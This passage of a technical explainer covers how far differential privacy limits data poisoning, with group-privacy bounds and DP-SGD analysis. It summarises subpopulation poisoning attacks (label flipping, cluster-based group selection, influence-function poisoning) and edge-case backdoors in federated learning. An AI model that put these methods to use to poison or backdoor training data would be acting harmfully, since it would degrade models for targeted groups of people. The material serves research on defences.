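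3. Treat j as random. It follows a binomial distribution with k trials and probability q, so in the worst case the noisy sum follows a mixture of normal distributions, Σ_j Binom(j; k, q) · N(j, σ²). Without the poisoned records it follows N(0, σ²).
4. Combine the steps numerically. The log of the ratio between the two probabilities is called the privacy loss, and its total over the run determines ε and δ.

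For a single step with σ = 1, q = 1 per cent and ten poisoned records, this mixture can raise the chance of an outcome from 1 per cent to at most 1.9 per cent. If all ten records were always in the batch, the outcome would be almost certain.

*Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) introduced the idea of treating the shift as random and suggested using it for groups in DP-SGD. Ganesh tested it with 2,000 steps, a sampling probability of 1 per cent and δ = 10⁻⁶, a common set-up for training on CIFAR-10. The group's ε grew almost in proportion to k, even when it reached about 50. With the looser version of the lemma, ε grew exponentially.

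The lemma gives such a weak bound here because the developer wants a fixed δ for the whole group. That requires starting from a one-record guarantee whose δ is smaller by a factor of k · e^(kε). A smaller δ means a larger ε, which requires an even smaller δ. At σ = 1, the TensorFlow Privacy library returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more because the numbers had become too small for it to handle.

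The group's ε grows in proportion to k, so the limit on poisoning, which contains e^ε, grows exponentially with k. At ε = 50, the limit is vacuous for any realistic attack. The direct method therefore helps only when there is enough noise to keep the group's ε small.

Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification*, give an example in which analysing the group directly does help. They set σ = 5, a sampling probability of 0.1 per cent, and a target of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for a group of 16 records. They can train for more than 1,000 steps with the direct analysis, but fewer than 100 if they convert the one-record bound to a group bound. For the spam filter, meeting this target would mean that 16 planted records could raise a 1 per cent chance of blocking the invoice to at most 7.4 per cent. However, 1,000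 steps at this sampling rate use each record only once on average, and developers usually train for many passes over the data.

The advantage of analysing the group directly, rather than converting the one-record bound, builds up over the course of training. Schuchardt and colleagues find that the two approaches give nearly the same result for one step with a lot of noise and rare sampling. With less noise and 20 per cent of the records in each batch, the direct analysis can be much better even for a single step. They also compare it with an older method that is the best possible when only the noise's privacy parameters are known, not its shape. That method mainly separates batches with no group members from batches with at least one. It matches the direct analysis for one record but is weaker for two or more, because a batch with one planted record is much less harmful than a batch with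 several.

### Removals, relabelling and fixed batches

Ganesh's theorem covers added records or removed records, but not both at once. Schuchardt and colleagues allow both, so their analysis applies directly to relabelling, because relabelling k records means removing k and inserting k others. The worst case then compares two mixtures, one shifted up by the removed records and the other shifted down by the inserted ones. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* uses this analysis for an attacker who makes up to a given number of additions and removals in any combination. It analyses each combination separately and takes the worst, which gives a stronger guarantee than one bound for all of them.

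Many developers use batches of fixed size instead of drawing each record independently. A poisoned record in such a batch replaces an honest one, so it can shift the sum by 2 instead of 1. Ganesh shows that the same method works with double the shift and a hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, in place of the binomial. When the dataset is much larger than the batch and the batch is much larger than k, the resulting ε is almost the same as for independent sampling with half the noise.

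### The final model

Ganesh shows that the direct analysis is exact for at least one training problem, in which the model has a single parameter, the honest records have zero gradient, and every planted record has the same full-length gradient at every step. This result assumes an observer who sees the parameter after every step, but a poisoner cares only about the final model. The final model reveals less than the full sequence of parameter values, so the true limit on poisoning could be lower. Ganesh conjectures that the difference is marginal or zero for general non-convex losses, but nobody has proved this.

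For the one-parameter problem, we can calculate the effect on the final model, because the gradients don't depend on the parameter and so add up over the steps, as does the noise. With Ganesh's 2,000 steps and 1 per cent sampling probability, and σ = 1, the total noise has a standard deviation of about 45. Each planted record enters about 20 batches, so it moves the final parameter by about 0.45 standard deviations. If the attack succeeds when the parameter passes a threshold that clean training passes 1 per cent of the time, its success rate is about 3 per cent with one planted record, 46 per cent with five and 98 per cent with ten.

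DP-SGD's protection can therefore weaken this quickly even if the attacker never sees the intermediate steps. But the example is artificial. In ordinary training, the gradients of honest records counteract those of planted records, and a planted record's gradient usually shrinks as the model learns to fit it. An attacker may need many more than ten records to achieve the same effect on a real model.

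### The number of records and their share

None of Ma and colleagues' theorems include n, the size of the training set. At the same ε, the limit on the effect of ten poisoned records is the same in a training set of 1,000 records as in one of ten million. This helps the defender if the attacker can make only a few changes, because the limit is no weaker for a small dataset. But many attackers control a share of the data, so they supply more poisoned records as the dataset grows. An attacker who controls 0.1 per cent of the data supplies one record in a dataset of 1,000 and 1,000 records in a dataset of a million. At ε = 0.5, 1,000 poisoned records give a factor of e^500. To reduce that factor to e, the developer would need ε = 0.001.

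Even an ε this small may not be enough. In the Netflix example, 5,000 malicious accounts made up 1 per cent of users. With ε = 0.001 for each account, the factor is e^5, or about 148, the same as for ten poisoned emails at ε = 0.5.

A large dataset helps indirectly, because a small ε then reduces accuracy less. For the mean with Laplace noise of scale b, ε is 1/(nb), so kε = (k/n)/b. For a fixed amount of noise, the limit on poisoning the mean therefore depends on the share k/n. A model developer can likewise keep ε fixed or use the extra data to lower it, and the amount of noise needed for a given k determines how much accuracy is lost.

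The number of poisoned records, k, for which the bound is informative also depends on p, the attack's chance of success after clean training. Under pure differential privacy, the bound e^(kε) · p reaches 1 when k = ln(1/p)/ε. At ε = 0.5, it stays below 1 for up to nine records if p is 1 per cent, and for up to 27 if p is one in a million.

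## When a private algorithm tolerates a fixed fraction of bad data

The less often a private algorithm fails on clean data, the more poisoned records it can withstand. Failure can be any outcome the user wants to avoid, such as an estimate too far from the truth. If a purely ε-private algorithm fails on clean data with probability β, then by group privacy it fails after k records are changed with probability at most e^(kε) · β. This bound stays below 1 until k reaches ln(1/β)/ε.

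Suppose an algorithm with ε = 0.1 fails once in a billion runs on clean data, so β = 10⁻⁹. After k = 103 changes to the data, the failure probability grows by a factor of at most e^(kε), about 29,700, so the algorithm fails in fewer than 3 runs out of 100,000. At 208 changes, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer guarantees anything. For any ε and β, the bound halfway to that limit is about the square root of β.

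### The effect of δ

This result does not hold with a customary δ of 10⁻⁵. The δ term of the group privacy lemma passes 1 at 93 changes and reaches 2.8 at 103, and the bound stays below 3 in 100,000 only up to two changes. A δ of about 10⁻¹⁰ would be small enough, since it only doubles the original bound at 103 changes.

Gaussian noise again does better than the lemma suggests. If the noise just meets ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, its μ is about 0.0325, and Dong and colleagues' formula limits the probability of failure after 103 changes to about 0.4 per cent. This is much higher than 3 in 100,000 but still a useful guarantee.

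Another idea is to remove δ. *Purifying Approximate Differential Privacy with Randomized Post-processing* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) converts algorithms with a positive δ into purely private ones by adding calibrated noise to their output. For an algorithm with only two possible answers, *Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (2026) shows that simply flipping the answer with probability δ/(e^ε − 1 + 2δ) makes the algorithm purely private at the same ε.

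In the example, this means flipping about one answer in 10,500. Each flip turns a correct answer into a failure, so β rises from 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁴, and the bound again becomes vacuous at 93 changes, as it did before the conversion. Purification therefore helps against poisoning only if it also keeps β tiny.

### From a number of records to a fraction

A limit of 207 records is 2 per cent of a training set of 10,000, but 0.02 per cent of a million. At a fixed ε, an algorithm can tolerate a fixed fraction of bad data only if ln(1/β) grows in proportion to n. For example, tolerating 1 per cent bad data in a million records at ε = 0.1 requires a β below 10⁻⁴³⁴.

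The noisy mean tolerates a fixed fraction of bad records. With n values between 0 and 1 and Laplace noise of scale 1/(nε), the published mean is off by more than α with probability β = e^(−αnε). The number of bad records it tolerates, ln(1/β)/ε, is therefore αn, which is a fraction α of the data whatever n and ε are.

For example, with 1,000 people and ε = 0.5, the noise exceeds 0.1 with probability e^−50. After 50 changes, the bound on the probability of an error above 0.1 is e^−25, or about 1 in 70 billion. A direct calculation gives the same result. Fifty people can move the mean by at most 0.05, so the total error can exceed 0.1 only if the noise exceeds 0.05, which has probability e^−25.

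Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, turn the argument into a general theorem. For any (ε, δ)-private algorithm that gives a good answer with probability at least 1 − β, the looser version of the group privacy lemma limits the probability of failure after k changes to

e^(kε) · (β + kδ).

It follows that the probability of failure stays small as long as the fraction of changed records is below a constant times the smaller of

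ln(1/β)/(εn) and ln(1/δ)/(εn + ln n).

For a fixed ε, a private algorithm tolerates a fixed fraction of bad data only if both β and δ are exponentially small in n, and the usual choices of δ are far too large.

The theorem has a striking consequence for estimating means. Suppose the data come from a normal distribution in d dimensions, with standard deviation 1 in every direction. Leaving out constants and a term for the range of possible means, the best private estimators reach an error of α with

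n ≈ (d + ln(1/β))/α² + (d + ln(1/β))/(αε)

records. Here ln(1/β) is added to d, so once there are enough records to cope with the dimension, further records can go towards making β smaller. If ε is no larger than α, ln(1/β) can be about αεn, and the tolerated fraction is then about α. An estimator accurate to 0.05 standard deviations can thus withstand a share of bad records in the region of 5 per cent, though its designers may have thought only about privacy.

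Not every private estimator tolerates a fixed fraction of bad data. Georgiev and Hopkins compare algorithms for estimating a mean with only s non-zero coordinates. One of theirs needs a number of records proportional to s² + ln(1/β), and it tolerates a fraction of bad data that hardly depends on s. A faster one needs s² · ln(1/β), so the same reduction in β requires s² times as many additional records, and the fraction of bad data it is guaranteed to tolerate shrinks as 1/s², a factor of 400 when s is 20. Both algorithms can have the same ε, so you can't tell from ε alone which one resists poisoning better.

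Repeating the algorithm and taking a majority vote doesn't solve this. It reduces β, as it does for other randomised algorithms, but Georgiev and Hopkins point out that each run also weakens the privacy guarantee. With m runs, ln(1/β) and the total ε both grow roughly in proportion to m, so the number of tolerated records stays about the same.

### Building a private algorithm from a robust one

Estimators that withstand bad data can also help in building private algorithms. Statisticians have studied such estimators since the 1960s, and Dwork and Lei (2009), in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*, proposed them as a starting point. One of their examples is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data. Their algorithm counts how many records would have to change before the range became noticeably different, and adds noise to the count. If the noisy count is high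 enough (above about 86 for 10,000 records), the algorithm publishes the range with a little noise. Otherwise it repeats the test once with shifted boundaries for "noticeably different", and gives no answer if that fails too.

*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) and *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) independently introduced a more general construction.

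1. Choose a robust estimator, such as the median.
2. Give each possible answer a score, which is the smallest number of records that would have to change before the robust estimator gave that answer. The estimator's actual answer scores 0.
3. Pick an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε · score/2).

Suppose the median age of 101 patients is 50, and about 20 of them are between 50 and 60. Moving the median to 60 takes about 20 changes, so at ε = 1 the algorithm is e^10, or about 22,000, times less likely to return 60 than 50. The algorithm would be useless for the mean if ages had no upper limit, because every wrong answer would have a score of at most 1 and the algorithm would choose almost uniformly at random.

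The construction is private because changing one record changes every score by at most 1. This changes each answer's weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and the total weight by at most the same factor. An answer's probability is its weight divided by the total, so it changes by a factor of at most e^ε, which is the condition for pure differential privacy.

Its accuracy comes from the robustness of the original estimator. An answer with a score of K is one that the estimator could give after K changes, so if the estimator withstands K changes, that answer is still close to the truth. Answers with higher scores may be far off, but each is very unlikely. The remaining danger is that there are so many of them that one gets picked anyway. Asi and colleagues show that this is unlikely if the estimator withstands

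2 · [d · ln(R/α₀ + 1) + ln(1/β)]/ε

changes, where R limits the size of the answer and α₀ is the resolution at which the algorithm distinguishes answers. The private version then has at most four times the error of the robust one, and fails with probability at most 2β.

For a single number with R/α₀ = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁹, the robust estimator has to withstand 553 changes. The resulting private estimator fails with probability at most 2 × 10⁻⁹, so by the argument at the start of this section it withstands about 200 changes. In this case, converting a robust estimator into a private one and back reduces the number of changes it withstands by a factor of less than three.

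Asi and colleagues use this round trip to prove that privacy and robustness are nearly equivalent for one-dimensional estimates. Under mild conditions, the best error of an ε-private estimator equals, up to a constant factor, the best error of an estimator that tolerates about ln(n)/ε bad records, though the two may have slightly different probabilities of failure. As n grows, that many records is a shrinking fraction of the data. Researchers in robust statistics usually aim to tolerate a fixed fraction, and for that the private estimator needs the exponentially small β.

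In higher dimensions the two conditions differ more, because the number of changes the robust estimator must withstand grows with d. Computing the scores is also hard, since it can mean searching every way of altering the dataset. For the mean and covariance of normal data, Hopkins and colleagues replace this search with an optimisation problem that a computer can solve in a reasonable time. Their estimator of the mean is purely private and also tolerates a fixed fraction η of bad records, which add roughly η to its error. They note that most earlier private estimators with reasonable running times did not have a small enough β to get such robustness automatically.

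Fast private algorithms may be unavoidably less accurate than slow ones. In *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) apply the construction to the mean of the sample itself, which they need to combine data with prior knowledge. Ignoring constants and logarithms, privacy adds an error of d/(εn) if computing time is unlimited, and their fast algorithm adds a further d^(3/4)/(ε^(1/2) · n^(3/4)). With a million records, 1,000 dimensions and ε = 1, the total added error is about 0.001 with unlimited computing time and 0.007 with the fast algorithm. They also give evidence, based on a standard but unproved test of computational difficulty, that no fast algorithm can do better when β is exponentially small in d.

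An attacker can still shift an estimate somewhat even if it stays close to the truth. In *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measure how far an estimate moves when someone changes a fraction η of the data. For normally distributed data with n records and d dimensions, they prove that any estimator with the best possible accuracy on clean data can be moved by at least a constant times η + √(ηd/n). The second term is larger when there are more dimensions than changed records. For example, if an attacker changes 1 per cent of 10,000 records, the second term is larger above 100 dimensions.

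### Why this doesn't carry over to neural networks

The proofs for means require knowing what kind of distribution the data come from and how the estimator's error behaves. No comparable proof of a tiny β is known for a neural network trained with DP-SGD. A developer could try to measure β instead, but 1,000 training runs without a failure would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that β is below about 0.3 per cent. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, this limit gives a useful bound for up to 58 poisoned records. Showing that β is below 10⁻⁹ would take about three billion such runs.

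For many attacks, β is probably not tiny. Clean training may almost never produce a network with overall accuracy below 50 per cent, so the argument could plausibly help against an attacker who wants to make the model useless. But a targeted attacker needs only one wrong answer, and if clean training gives that answer in one run out of ten, the bound at ε = 0.1 is vacuous after 23 poisoned records.

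The usual privacy parameters are also too large. For DP-SGD, a smaller δ means a larger ε, which is often already large. At ε = 10, even a β of 10⁻⁹ and a δ of zero would give a useful bound for at most two poisoned records.

Making a robust training method private is hard when the model has many parameters. For a model with a million parameters, ε = 1 and R/α₀ = 1,000, the theorem of Asi and colleagues requires the robust method to withstand nearly 14 million changed records. Many training sets contain fewer records than that.

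## Subpopulation attacks and why the protection fades

In a subpopulation attack, k grows with the size of the targeted group, because the attacker usually has to outweigh the group's honest records. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) defined this kind of attack and tested it on tables, images and text.

In their definition, the attacker chooses a filter function that marks every possible input as inside or outside the group. The attacker then adds training records to maximise the rise in the model's error rate inside the group, called the target damage, while minimising the rise outside it, called the collateral damage. This is a targeted attack if the filter selects a single input and an availability attack if it selects every input. Jagielski and colleagues measure both kinds of damage on test inputs that the attacker has never seen, so an attack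 that works only on a fixed list of inputs doesn't count.

### Choosing a group and making the poison

An attacker can choose a group with FeatureMatch, which selects everyone who shares certain annotated features, such as a combination of education, race and gender. ClusterMatch needs no annotations. The attacker trains a model on their own data and records each input's representation, which is the set of numbers that one of the model's layers computes for it. Inputs that the model treats alike have similar representations. A standard clustering algorithm then uses these to sort the inputs into, for example, 100 groups. On CIFAR-10, clustering by the last layer of a small network led to an average target damage of 33 percentage points in the five worst-hit groups, compared with 19 points for clustering by raw pixels.

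ClusterMatch nearly always did more damage than FeatureMatch, but its groups are harder to describe. One cluster of face photographs consisted mostly of older white men. An attacker who wants to harm a particular group of people may therefore prefer FeatureMatch.

The attacker in these experiments can add records but can't change or delete any. They don't know the training data or the model's parameters, but they have similar data of their own and usually know the model's architecture. The simplest way to make poisoned records is label flipping. For a group with m honest training records, the attacker takes αm records from the same group in their own data, gives them all the same wrong label, and adds them to the training set. Here α is the poisoning rate, and at α = 1 the group has as many poisoned records as honest ones. Each poisoned record is hard to spot because everything except its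 label is real.

The attacker can also adjust the features. Jagielski and colleagues tried this on face photographs with a network in which they trained only the last layer. At α = 1, label flipping raised the error in ten groups by 8 points on average. Adjusting the pixels by following a gradient doubled this to 16 points. Using influence functions, which estimate how a change to one training record affects later predictions, raised it to 39. But the influence method took about 5.4 hours per attack and was too slow to use when they trained the whole network. The gradient method could still be used there, but it did less damage than label flipping.

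### How much damage the attacks do

The experiments used models that recognised objects (CIFAR-10), classified faces by gender (UTKFace), judged whether film reviews were positive (IMDB) and predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 (Adult census data). The table shows what label flipping did to the worst-hit cluster at α = 1. The last column, which isn't from the paper, gives the value of ε below which the group privacy bound e^(kε) · p stays under 1, assuming that a privately trained model would misclassify a member of the group 10 per cent of the time without poison.

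| Dataset | Poisoned records | Rise in the group's error (points) | ε needed for a useful bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 29 | 50 | below 0.079 |
| Adult | 48 | 38 | below 0.048 |
| CIFAR-10 | 126 | 74 | below 0.018 |
| IMDB | 129 | 20 | below 0.018 |

The record counts are approximate because the paper mostly lists group sizes averaged over several poisoning rates. Even so, the required ε is far below what deep learning practitioners usually accept. At ε = 1, the smallest of these attacks gives a factor of e^29, about 4 trillion.

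The attacks did little harm outside the targeted group. Averaged over the five worst-hit groups, the error on the rest of the data rose by 2.9 points on UTKFace, 1.4 on Adult, 1.3 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on IMDB. A developer who checks only overall accuracy could easily miss changes this small. The 126 poisoned CIFAR-10 images made up only half a per cent of the training set.

Attackers don't always need as many poisoned records as the target group has honest ones. On UTKFace, adding half as many, an average of 19, still raised the error in the five worst-hit groups by 24 points. When the attacker had to guess the model's architecture and used clusters from a different network, the damage on CIFAR-10 fell to about 16 points for most groups.

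Attacks on annotated groups can also target people by race or gender. With two poisoned records for every clean one, the Adult model's accuracy for Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4 to 76.7 per cent.

### The defences that Jagielski and colleagues tried

Jagielski and colleagues tested five defences against these attacks but did not test private training. On general models, TRIM and ILTM both work by repeatedly training a model and discarding the records with the highest loss. SEVER discards records whose gradients look unusual. Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for small, odd subsets of records in a network's internal representations.

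The results were uneven, even though TRIM and SEVER were given the exact number of poisoned records, which real developers don't have. At α = 2 on UTKFace, TRIM completely removed a 48-point increase in error in one group, but in another group the damage rose from 24 to 26 points. Activation clustering found every poisoned record on UTKFace, but it removed a quarter of the training set in all, including so much honest data that the damage only fell from 22 to 19 points. Spectral signatures found 45 per cent of the poisoned records there, and the damage rose to 29 points.

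TRIM can make matters worse. In a small example, Jagielski and colleagues generated three groups of 20 records each and added 30 poisoned records to one of them. The model fitted the poisoned records, so the honest records in that group had the higher loss, and TRIM discarded them.

### The impossibility theorem

This failure suggests a more general problem, which is that an algorithm given only the data has no obvious way to detect that most of a group's labels are wrong. Jagielski and colleagues prove this as a theorem for a simplified learner, using a data model adapted from Vitaly Feldman's work. The theorem has four premises.

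1. The data come from G groups that don't overlap, and the learner knows which group each record belongs to.
2. The learner chooses one label, 0 or 1, for each group, and gives it to all of the group's members.
3. Its choice for a group depends only on the labels of that group's own training records. They call such a learner locally dependent.
4. It chooses the label that makes the fewest errors on those records, which is the majority label.

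Given n training records divided into G groups, the theorem states that an attacker who adds at most n/G records can change the learner's output with probability above one half. The smallest group has at most n/G records, because otherwise the groups would add up to more than n. The attacker copies that group, flips every label in the copy, and adds it to the training set. The learner then cannot distinguish the original records from the flipped ones. Strictly, the copy only produces a tie, and the attacker needs one more record to be certain of success.

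If the groups differ in size, the attack can be much smaller than n/G. Suppose there are 1,000 records in five groups and the smallest group makes up 1 per cent of the population. The first bound allows for 200 poisoned records, but the smallest group will probably contain about ten, and 20 poisoned records are very likely to be enough. Jagielski and colleagues put the probability at 99.3 per cent. (The formula they print is slightly too optimistic in general. The standard version gives 96.4 per cent here, while a direct calculation gives about 99.8.)

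The theorem covers only the smallest group, which may not be the one the attacker cares about. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) proves a version for relabelling that covers every group. An attacker who flips more than half of a group's labels changes the majority label, and so the learner's answer for the whole group.

The theorem depends mainly on its premise about local dependence. Feldman showed that the premise fits nearest-neighbour methods, mixture models and linear models with very many parameters, and he suggested on empirical grounds that it also fits neural networks. In the experiments it fit neural networks only roughly, since poison did damage before it outnumbered the honest records and no group's accuracy fell to zero even at α = 2. Jagielski and colleagues also point out that the theorem covers only defences that work without human help. A developer could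 collect a carefully vetted test set and examine each group separately, but would have to know which groups to examine.

The theorem doesn't settle whether private training is vulnerable to the attack. The learner in the theorem takes a plain majority vote, whereas a private learner has to add noise, which could conceivably help it resist.

### The argument from flipped labels

Differential privacy can't protect a subpopulation from poisoning, at least if the model must also learn about that group from the group's own labels. This follows from group privacy, without any assumption about local dependence.

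Suppose a hospital's training set D includes m patients over eighty, all with the label "benefits from the drug". Let D* be the same data with those m labels changed to "doesn't benefit". Either dataset could be honest, because the drug might or might not work at that age. We would like a learner that gives the right answer for these patients with probability at least 1 − β in both cases. On D, it must then predict a benefit with probability at least 1 − β, and on D* with probability at most β. The two datasets differ in m records, so under pure differential privacy

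1 − β ≤ e^(mε) · β, and therefore mε ≥ ln((1 − β)/β).

The right-hand side is ln 9, or about 2.2, for β = 0.1 and about 4.6 for β = 0.01. A learner with ε = 0.1 therefore needs at least 22 patients over eighty to be right 90 per cent of the time, and at least 46 to be right 99 per cent.

Now suppose that the drug does work and an attacker relabels all m patients. The learner receives D*, the same dataset it would receive if the drug didn't work and nobody had changed the labels. It therefore predicts "doesn't benefit", which is now wrong, with probability at least 1 − β. So if a private learner can learn about a group from m records, an attacker who relabels those records can make it predict wrongly just as reliably.

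A positive δ hardly changes this. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the minimum value of mε for β = 0.1 is still about 2.2, or 22 patients. If the algorithm uses Gaussian noise that just meets this guarantee, the minimum rises to 79 patients, because Gaussian noise gives better group privacy than ε and δ alone imply. The attacker then has to relabel at least 79 patients, but the learner also needs that many before it can learn anything reliable about the group.

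The one exception to this argument is a learner that can classify the group correctly without using the group's labels, by relying on other patients or on outside data that the attacker can't change. If people over eighty respond to the drug like everyone else, a simple model can get them right even when all their labels are wrong, because it can't learn a separate rule for them. For the same reason, it would get them wrong if they really did respond differently and their labels were correct.

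### Relabelling part of a group

The attacker may not have to relabel the whole group. To see how many records it takes, suppose the learner decides by a noisy vote. It subtracts the number of "doesn't benefit" labels in the group from the number of "benefits" labels, adds Laplace noise with scale 20, and predicts a benefit if the result is positive. Relabelling one record changes the difference by 2, so the vote has ε = 0.1 for replacements.

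With 33 honest patients, the vote is wrong 9.6 per cent of the time. No private learner can do much better, since the tighter group privacy theorem by Dong and colleagues raises the minimum mε for β = 0.1 from 2.2 to about 3.2. With 500 honest patients, the vote almost never fails. The table below shows what happens when an attacker relabels some of the 500.

| Relabelled patients | Chance of the wrong answer |
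|---|---|
| 0 | less than 1 in 100 billion |
| 200 | 0.3% |
| 250 | 50% |
| 300 | 99.7% |

The vote works even if almost half of the group's data is bad, which agrees with the earlier result that a very reliable private algorithm tolerates a fixed fraction of bad data. But here the fraction is a share of the group, and in a training set of a million, 250 patients are 0.025 per cent of the data.

The noise does not help with this either. An ordinary majority vote would certainly withstand 249 relabelled patients, so the resistance comes from the unaltered labels. Differential privacy can still be useful if the alternative is a model that a few records could sway, but once an attacker controls most of the labels in a group, more noise only makes the answer more random.

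### Inserting records

Inserting a record leaves the honest ones in place, so it changes the difference in the noisy vote by 1 instead of 2, and an attacker needs twice as many records as with relabelling. With 500 honest patients, 500 insertions make the result wrong half the time, and 600 make it wrong 99.7 per cent of the time.

The vote's ε for insertions is also half as large, at 0.05, so 600 insertions and 300 relabelled records both give kε = 30.

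The flipped-label argument also needs an extra assumption when the attacker inserts records instead of relabelling them. Relabelled data look exactly like honest data from a different world, but after an insertion the group contains both honest and false labels, and differential privacy alone doesn't determine which labels the learner follows. A learner could return no prediction whenever a group's labels conflict. The noisy vote and the learner in the impossibility theorem both follow the majority.

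If a group has no honest records, the attacker has none to outvote. Before the attack, the noisy vote is equally likely to be right or wrong, and inserting 33 records makes it wrong 90 per cent of the time. It would take the same number of records from honest patients to make the vote right 90 per cent of the time.

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, designed attacks for inputs of this kind. They studied federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send their updates to a central server. Their edge-case backdoors make the model misclassify inputs that look easy but are unlikely to appear in the training or test data. They inserted such backdoors into models for image classification, text recognition, text prediction and sentiment analysis, though this took careful tuning. They also proved that robustness to backdoors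 in general requires robustness to adversarial examples (inputs altered at the time of use to fool a model), which is itself a major unsolved problem.

A private model may learn little about such a rare input from clean data, so p, the chance of error, may be high before any poisoning. At ε = 0.1 and p = 50 per cent, the bound allows seven poisoned records to raise the chance of error to 75 per cent. In federated learning, a malicious participant can send a whole update instead of a single record, so the guarantee helps only if it covers everything one participant contributes.

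### One poisoned record and a group of 500

At ε = 0.1, kε is 0.1 for a single poisoned record, which can raise a 10 per cent chance of error to at most about 11 per cent. For a group of 500 relabelled records, kε is 50, and the bound lets the chance of error rise by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹.

Attacks on one input often fall between these extremes. According to Jagielski and colleagues, attacking a single test input of a neural network trained from scratch takes around 50 poisoned records. At ε = 0.1, kε is 5 and the factor is 148, so the bound is useful only if the clean model makes the error less than 0.7 per cent of the time.

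The bound depends on the number of poisoned records, not the number of inputs harmed, so an attack on a group of inputs is a problem for differential privacy when it needs many records. Jagielski and colleagues used a single poisoned training image to attack sets of thirty dog photographs, and in the easiest set the model misclassified all thirty. When the photographs came from one cluster, the five most successful attacks made the model misclassify 60 per cent of them on average, compared with 24 per cent when the photographs were selected at random. These models were trained without differential privacy. With private training at ε = 0.1, one such image could multiply the chance of misclassifying all thirty by at most 1.1.

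For the group of 500, a developer could try to restore the protection by lowering ε to 0.002, which brings both kε and mε down to 1. By the flipped-label argument, the learner then can't be right about the group more than 73 per cent of the time on both D and D*. Any ε low enough to protect a group against the relabelling of all its records is too low for the learner to learn about the group from those records. This is one reason private models tend to be less accurate on small groups even when nobody attacks them.

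### An attack on ten neighbouring patients

Ma and colleagues ran an experiment close to a subpopulation attack on a private learner. They used the medical records of 310 orthopaedic patients, each with six measurements and a label marking the patient's vertebrae as normal or abnormal. They picked an abnormal patient at random, found the ten most similar abnormal patients, and tried to make the model classify all ten as normal.

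The model was logistic regression at ε = 0.1, made private in two ways. One version added a random term to the loss before minimising it, and the other added noise to the finished parameters. The attack altered the measurements of 20 to 100 patients but no labels. It searched for the best alterations by gradient descent, either accounting for the learner's noise or, in a simpler version, ignoring it.

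The attack succeeded against both versions by Ma and colleagues' standard. They counted it as a success if the expected loss on the ten patients, with "normal" as the target label, fell below ln 2 (about 0.69), which is the loss of a model that gives each patient an even chance of being normal. Success therefore means that the model leaned towards "normal" on the whole, though it may still have diagnosed some of the ten correctly.

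Group privacy doesn't rule this out. With 20 altered patients, kε is 2, and the bound allows the expected loss to fall to 14 per cent of its clean value. With 100 patients, almost a third of the dataset, kε is 10, and the bound allows the loss to fall to 0.005 per cent.

At ε = 0.1, a group of ten patients has mε = 1, which is too low for the model to learn reliably from their labels alone. It had to classify them mainly by their resemblance to other abnormal patients, which may be why the attacker had to alter far more than ten records. The same attack would probably need fewer records against a group that stood apart from the rest of the data.

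The experiment provides limited evidence because it used a linear model with six features and a group of ten patients whom the attacker knew in advance. It didn't test whether the effect carried over to new patients, and it didn't use DP-SGD or a neural network.

### Which groups are easiest to attack

The flipped-label argument depends only on a group's size, but in practice groups of the same size differ widely in how easy they are to poison. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) measured how many records an attacker has to insert to make a linear support vector machine misclassify at least half of a group. The study attacked over 12,000 groups in artificial two-dimensional datasets and 2,736 groups in the Adult data. It excluded groups that the clean model already got wrong.

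In datasets where the two classes overlapped heavily, most groups were easy to attack. In one such dataset of 2,000 records, the hardest of the illustrated groups needed only 70 poisoned records, or 3.5 per cent of the training set. Where the classes were well separated, the difficulty varied far more between groups. In one such dataset, the attacks needed poisoned records equal to between 5 and 36 per cent of the training set.

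Rose and colleagues found that the best predictor of this number was how much worse a model had to fit the clean data in order to misclassify the group. To measure this, they looked for the model with the lowest loss on the clean data that still misclassified at least half of the group, and compared its loss with the clean model's. If the difference was small, the attack needed little poisoned data, because the attacker could move the boundary between the classes past the group without misclassifying many other honest records. The group's size didn't predict the number, and neither did the clean model's accuracy or loss on the group.

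A group in the middle of a confidently classified region is therefore hard to attack, even if it is small. Two groups in the same artificial dataset were about equally large and equally far from the boundary, and the clean model classified both perfectly, but attacking one took half as many poisoned records as attacking the other.

Such differences are hard to predict from a description of the group. In the Adult data, Rose and colleagues compared two groups of women in clerical jobs. The groups differed only in recorded relationship status, were similar in size, and had perfect accuracy under the clean model. Attacking the "unmarried" group took poison equal to 2 per cent of the 15,682 training records, or about 310 records, while attacking the "not in family" group took 7 per cent, or about 1,100. At ε = 0.1, kε would be about 31 and 110 respectively, so the bound would be vacuous for both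 groups and would not reflect that one was more than three times harder to attack.

Among groups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly, the attack tended to be easier when more people with the same features earned over $50,000. These people already had the label that the attacker wanted the model to give to the rest. But the difficulty varied a lot even among groups with a similar share of high earners.

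The measured difficulty also depends on the attack. This attack steers the learner towards a target model that the attacker picks beforehand. In one example, it needed 87 poisoned records with a good target and 647 with a poor one, for the same group and goal. A better attack might need fewer records than any of these figures, so developers shouldn't treat them as safe limits.

### Larger models

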